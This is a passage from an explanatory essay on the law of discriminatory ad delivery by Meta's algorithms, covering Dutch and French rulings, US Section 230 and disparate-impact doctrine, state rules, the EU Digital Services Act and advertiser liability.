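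In the Netherlands, women made up 97% of the audience for a receptionist ad and 4% of the audience for a mechanic ad, though both had the same targeting. Price can't explain the gap, because a higher price for reaching women would have lowered their share of both audiences. Qualifications could explain part of it, because far more men than women are trained mechanics and Global Witness didn't pair jobs with similar requirements. The American researchers did, by comparing ads for Domino's and Instacart drivers. Qualifications are a weaker explanation for the receptionist ad's audience, because few receptionist jobs need training that men lack.

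### What the Dutch and French decisions ask of Meta

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights hears complaints under Dutch equal-treatment law. *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, by the complainants' lawyers at Prakken d'Oliveira, summarises its reasoning. The Institute held that showing job ads on Facebook is a service, which Meta Ireland must provide without discriminating by sex. The Global Witness results created a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta had to disprove but didn't.

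The complainants had no access to Meta's bids, predictions or code. They would probably have lost if they had needed to identify the component that caused the skew or show whether it used reinforcement learning. Article 19 of the EU's Directive 2006/54, on sex discrimination in employment, shifts the burden of proof in the same way. ERA (2026), an academy for European lawyers, covers this article in its slides on AI.

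The Institute also found that Meta has a duty of care to check how far its ad algorithm promotes stereotypes and to take measures to neutralise them. Meta hadn't shown that it did this. Dotto (2025), in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, likewise reports that the Institute expected Meta to monitor and adjust the algorithm. A platform therefore can't use its own failure to measure its audiences as a defence.

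Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it, according to Anadolu Ajansı. Meta won on one point, because the Institute did not find age discrimination, although Global Witness had found that some age groups saw the ads more than others.

Bannor also says Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses data such as age, interests, location and sex. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* similarly reports that Meta conceded gender data can be part of the algorithm. Proxies may therefore have been only part of the problem in the Dutch case, because a system that has a person's sex can use it without inferring it from the shops they follow.

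In France, the Défenseur des droits, an independent public watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* reports that the watchdog gave Meta three months to describe the measures it would take. A Meta spokesperson said the company disagreed and was assessing its options. The Défenseur can recommend changes and publicise a refusal to follow them, but can't fine Meta or rewrite its software.

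The French decision found that Meta's system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", in the translation quoted by HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Both authorities called the discrimination indirect, although this wording sounds like a description of direct discrimination. Classifying it as indirect helped Meta, because direct discrimination is much harder to justify.

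The American settlement specified a baseline and a maximum acceptable variance. The Dutch duty to "neutralise" stereotyping specifies neither, at least as the lawyers describe it. If Meta reduced the male share of a mechanic ad's audience from 96% to 80%, Meta and the complainants could disagree about whether that was enough. But this flexibility has an advantage, because a regulator that sets a number before seeing the platform's data may choose a bad one.

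In a case between Meta and the casino group Lucien Barrière, the Paris appeal court upheld a narrower order that was easier to check. Meta had to remove disputed gambling ads and take measures, particularly filtering, to stop them coming back. EU law generally forbids courts to make platforms monitor everything they host, but the European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Meta couldn't rely on that ban because the relevant provisions didn't apply to gambling. The order protects problem gamblers by removing particular ads for everyone, and doesn't require Meta to find out who was receiving them.

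### American cases and the Section 230 defence

In *Real Women in Trucking v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2022), the law firm Gupta Wessler asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal job-discrimination regulator, to investigate what the firm called systemic sex and age discrimination in job advertising on Facebook.

The Equal Rights Center, a civil-rights group in Washington, D.C., instead sued Meta in a local court in February 2025. It alleged that the company steers ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users and ads for public colleges towards white users, much as the college-ad audit had found. In July 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge decides only whether the alleged conduct would be illegal if it occurred, so the ruling doesn't establish that Meta discriminated. But it allows the case to continue towards discovery, in which Meta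 may have to hand over records that no outside tester has seen.

Platforms often defend themselves with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for content that other people provide. Because the advertiser wrote the ad, a platform can argue that choosing who sees it is part of publishing someone else's content. Plaintiffs reply that the harm in a case such as a job ad comes from the platform's own decision not to show it to some people, rather than from what the ad says.

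Two courts in California accepted versions of that reply in 2023. In *Vargas v. Facebook*, a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit over housing ads. In *Liapes v. Facebook*, a state appeals court revived one brought by a woman who said that her age and sex had kept her from seeing insurance ads. Both lawsuits also challenged Facebook's own targeting tools, which made it easier to treat the company as a contributor to the discrimination. When an advertiser targets everybody and the skew arises only in delivery, plaintiffs have no discriminatory targeting tool to point to, but the platform alone has chosen who sees the ad.

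Courts disagree more widely about algorithms that recommend posts and videos. Federal appeals courts in New York in 2019 and Virginia in 2025 treated such recommendations as publishing, which Section 230 protects. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia held in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own speech and therefore unprotected. The Supreme Court did not resolve the question when it came up in 2023.

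Cases over scam ads raise the same issue for people who saw too many ads. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest continue a lawsuit against Meta over fake investment ads that used his likeness. The judge would not assume that Meta's ad tools had been neutral. Lawyers have also avoided arguments about content by suing over a product's design. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *What jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube mean for tech companies' accountability* suggests that recent verdicts over platform design may open the way to claims about other products. Those juries weren't considering ad delivery, so their verdicts only indirectly support claims about it.

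### Does anyone have to intend it?

Even without Section 230, someone suing over a skewed audience needs a legal theory. The one that fits best is disparate impact, which covers neutral practices with unequal effects, but the US government has been abandoning it since 2025. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then planned to close its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its credit rules, and in January 2026 the housing department proposed dropping its own disparate-impact rules.

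Trump's order rests on the argument that companies afraid of unequal outcomes will treat people differently by race to even out the results, which is itself discrimination. This is a real issue for ad delivery because Meta's Variance Reduction System changes bids to alter the racial makeup of an audience. A company could worry that this kind of correction is easier to attack in court than the original skew.

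Defenders of disparate impact reply that a plaintiff can't win with unequal numbers alone. The plaintiff has to identify the practice that caused the difference, and the company can then justify it. Defenders also argue that intent is very hard to prove, even when it exists. With a learned bidding policy, there may be no intent, because λ can be too high for the ad to win auctions for women without anyone at the platform or the employer wanting that result or knowing about it.

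Even a platform that saw a skew on its dashboard and left it alone to get more clicks might escape liability for intentional discrimination under the standard in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, a 1979 constitutional case. The Supreme Court held that discriminatory intent means choosing a policy because of its harm to a group, not merely in spite of it.

An intent-based claim is stronger if the system uses the protected trait itself. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court held that an employer's policy that openly treats women differently is disparate treatment even if the employer means well. A model that takes sex as an input, as Meta's apparently did in the Netherlands, is closer to that case than one that relies on users' habits and the hours they are active. Leaving sex out could therefore reduce a platform's legal risk without making the audience more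 equal.

The federal retreat changes who enforces the law more than it changes the law itself. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act also covers it. Private parties can still sue under both laws, but they have to pay for the experts and test ads themselves.

The defences also differ by type of ad. Employment law allows a skew that reflects real differences in qualifications, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021), and a landlord can't appeal to qualifications in the same way. Housing law does let a defendant justify a practice that serves a valid interest, so the article is too strict in describing any skew by a protected trait in housing ads as illegal.

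States have kept or added rules of their own:

- **Washington, D.C.**, where the Equal Rights Center sued, prohibits practices with a discriminatory effect under its Human Rights Act.
- **California** extended its employment rules to automated decision systems in October 2025. Its examples of such systems include software that directs job ads to particular groups.
- **Illinois** has since January 2026 barred employers from using AI in recruitment or hiring if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group.
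- **New Jersey** adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025.

These rules also face federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, and criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination by name.

### What the Digital Services Act reveals

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) restricts some of the data that can be used for ads and gives outsiders ways to examine the results, but it doesn't set a limit on skew.

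The EU's Digital Services Act bans ads based on profiling with sensitive data, which includes race, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The ban would not have stopped Meta from using sex to deliver the Dutch job ads. Its effect on proxies is less clear. In a 2022 data-protection case, the EU's Court of Justice held that information which indirectly reveals a sensitive trait can count as sensitive. On a broad reading, the ban could cover any system with embeddings from which a probe can recover someone's race, and so most large ad systems. A narrower reading would cover only systems that deliberately infer race, and would exclude a bidder that learned a proxy for race from clicks.

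The DSA also bans ads based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the viewer is a minor, but it doesn't require platforms to collect more data to find out a user's age.

The largest platforms must keep a public archive of their ads that lists each ad's sponsor, dates, main targeting choices and number of people reached. The figures on Irish gambling ads came from Meta's archive. Platforms don't have to include bids or lost auctions, so researchers can find a skew in who saw an ad but can't tell whether price caused it.

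Enforcement has improved the archives somewhat. DWF's *Actualites nouvelles technologies* (2025) lists a €120 million fine under the DSA, which the European Commission imposed on X partly for defects in its ad archive and for obstructing researchers. It also lists transparency commitments from TikTok, which promised to show the targeting that advertisers chose and the sex, age group and country of the people an ad reached. With that data, anyone could repeat the Global Witness comparison on real employers' ads without buying any.

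Researchers have to request the missing prices through the DSA's data-access procedure, which opened in October 2025. A national regulator first vets the researchers and their project, which must concern a risk to society such as discrimination. The platform then has to provide the data. The Commission's examples of what researchers can request include data on ad targeting, the cost of clicks and the results of A/B tests. Those results could include a comparison of an old bidder with one trained by reinforcement learning, which outside studies have lacked.

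Even public data has been hard for researchers to get. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. Campaigners can sue under the DSA themselves, but in Tech Policy Press' interview *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement*, a member of a group that won such a case points out that the judgment applies only to Meta's users in the Netherlands. The interview also describes shrinking funds for such groups and American pressure on the Commission to slow enforcement.

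### What is an advertiser liable for if it didn't know?

An advertiser that excludes women through its own settings is in the weakest position to deny responsibility. The ACLU blamed employers as well as Facebook for job ads that targeted men, and in 2019 the EEOC found reasonable cause to believe that seven employers had broken the law by limiting who could see their Facebook ads. In 2021, Global Witness showed that Facebook's British system would still approve job ads that excluded women or people over 55, and withdrew the ads before anyone saw them. Meta has since restricted such targeting in more than 40 European countries and territories, according to *EU*, a Business & Human Rights Resource Centre report on the 2023 complaints.

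Suppose the employer in Chicago targets every adult in the city, chooses clicks as its goal, and reaches an audience that is 80% male without knowing it. Under US federal law, it hasn't intentionally discriminated. A disparate-impact claim doesn't require the employer to have known about the skew, so a woman who missed the ad could in principle sue, arguing that recruiting through Meta with a click goal was the practice that caused the harm. She would have to discover that the ad existed and show that the skew reduced women's chances of being hired. She might fail if the employer also advertised on job boards and women applied through those.

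The employer could defend optimizing for clicks as necessary to find applicants at a reasonable cost. The plaintiff could still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that affected women less. Optimizing for reach is an obvious candidate, unless it brings fewer applications.

Someone over 40 would find it harder to sue in Chicago, because the federal appeals court there ruled in *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019) that outside job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law. They would have to rely on state law. The new Illinois rule covers discriminatory effects, but courts would have to decide whether buying an ad that Meta's software delivers counts as using AI for recruitment.

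Ignorance is less of a defence for employers in Europe. The Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that an employer's liability for sex discrimination doesn't depend on fault, and the EU's sex-equality directive covers access to jobs, including recruitment. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination*, which reports the group's own test of job ads on Facebook and Google, warns that advertisers who use these platforms could be breaking the law. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has also described the risk for recruiters, since social media algorithms determine who sees a vacancy.

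An employer could answer that the platform chose who saw the ad and that the employer couldn't control that choice. The Dutch and French decisions don't settle that dispute, because the complainants complained about Meta. Global Witness placed the test ads itself, using neutral wording and targeting all adults. An employer that did the same would have had the same 96% male audience for its mechanic job.

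Data-protection law offers a possible precedent for sharing the blame. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that an organisation running a Facebook page was jointly responsible with Facebook for processing its visitors' data, although it received only anonymous statistics. The court reasoned that the organisation had set up the page and chosen which statistics it wanted. An advertiser that chooses a goal and pays for the result seems at least as involved, but joint responsibility need not be equal. It would make sense to expect the employer to read the gender report and try another goal, and Meta to find the cause, since only Meta has the data on bids and lost auctions.
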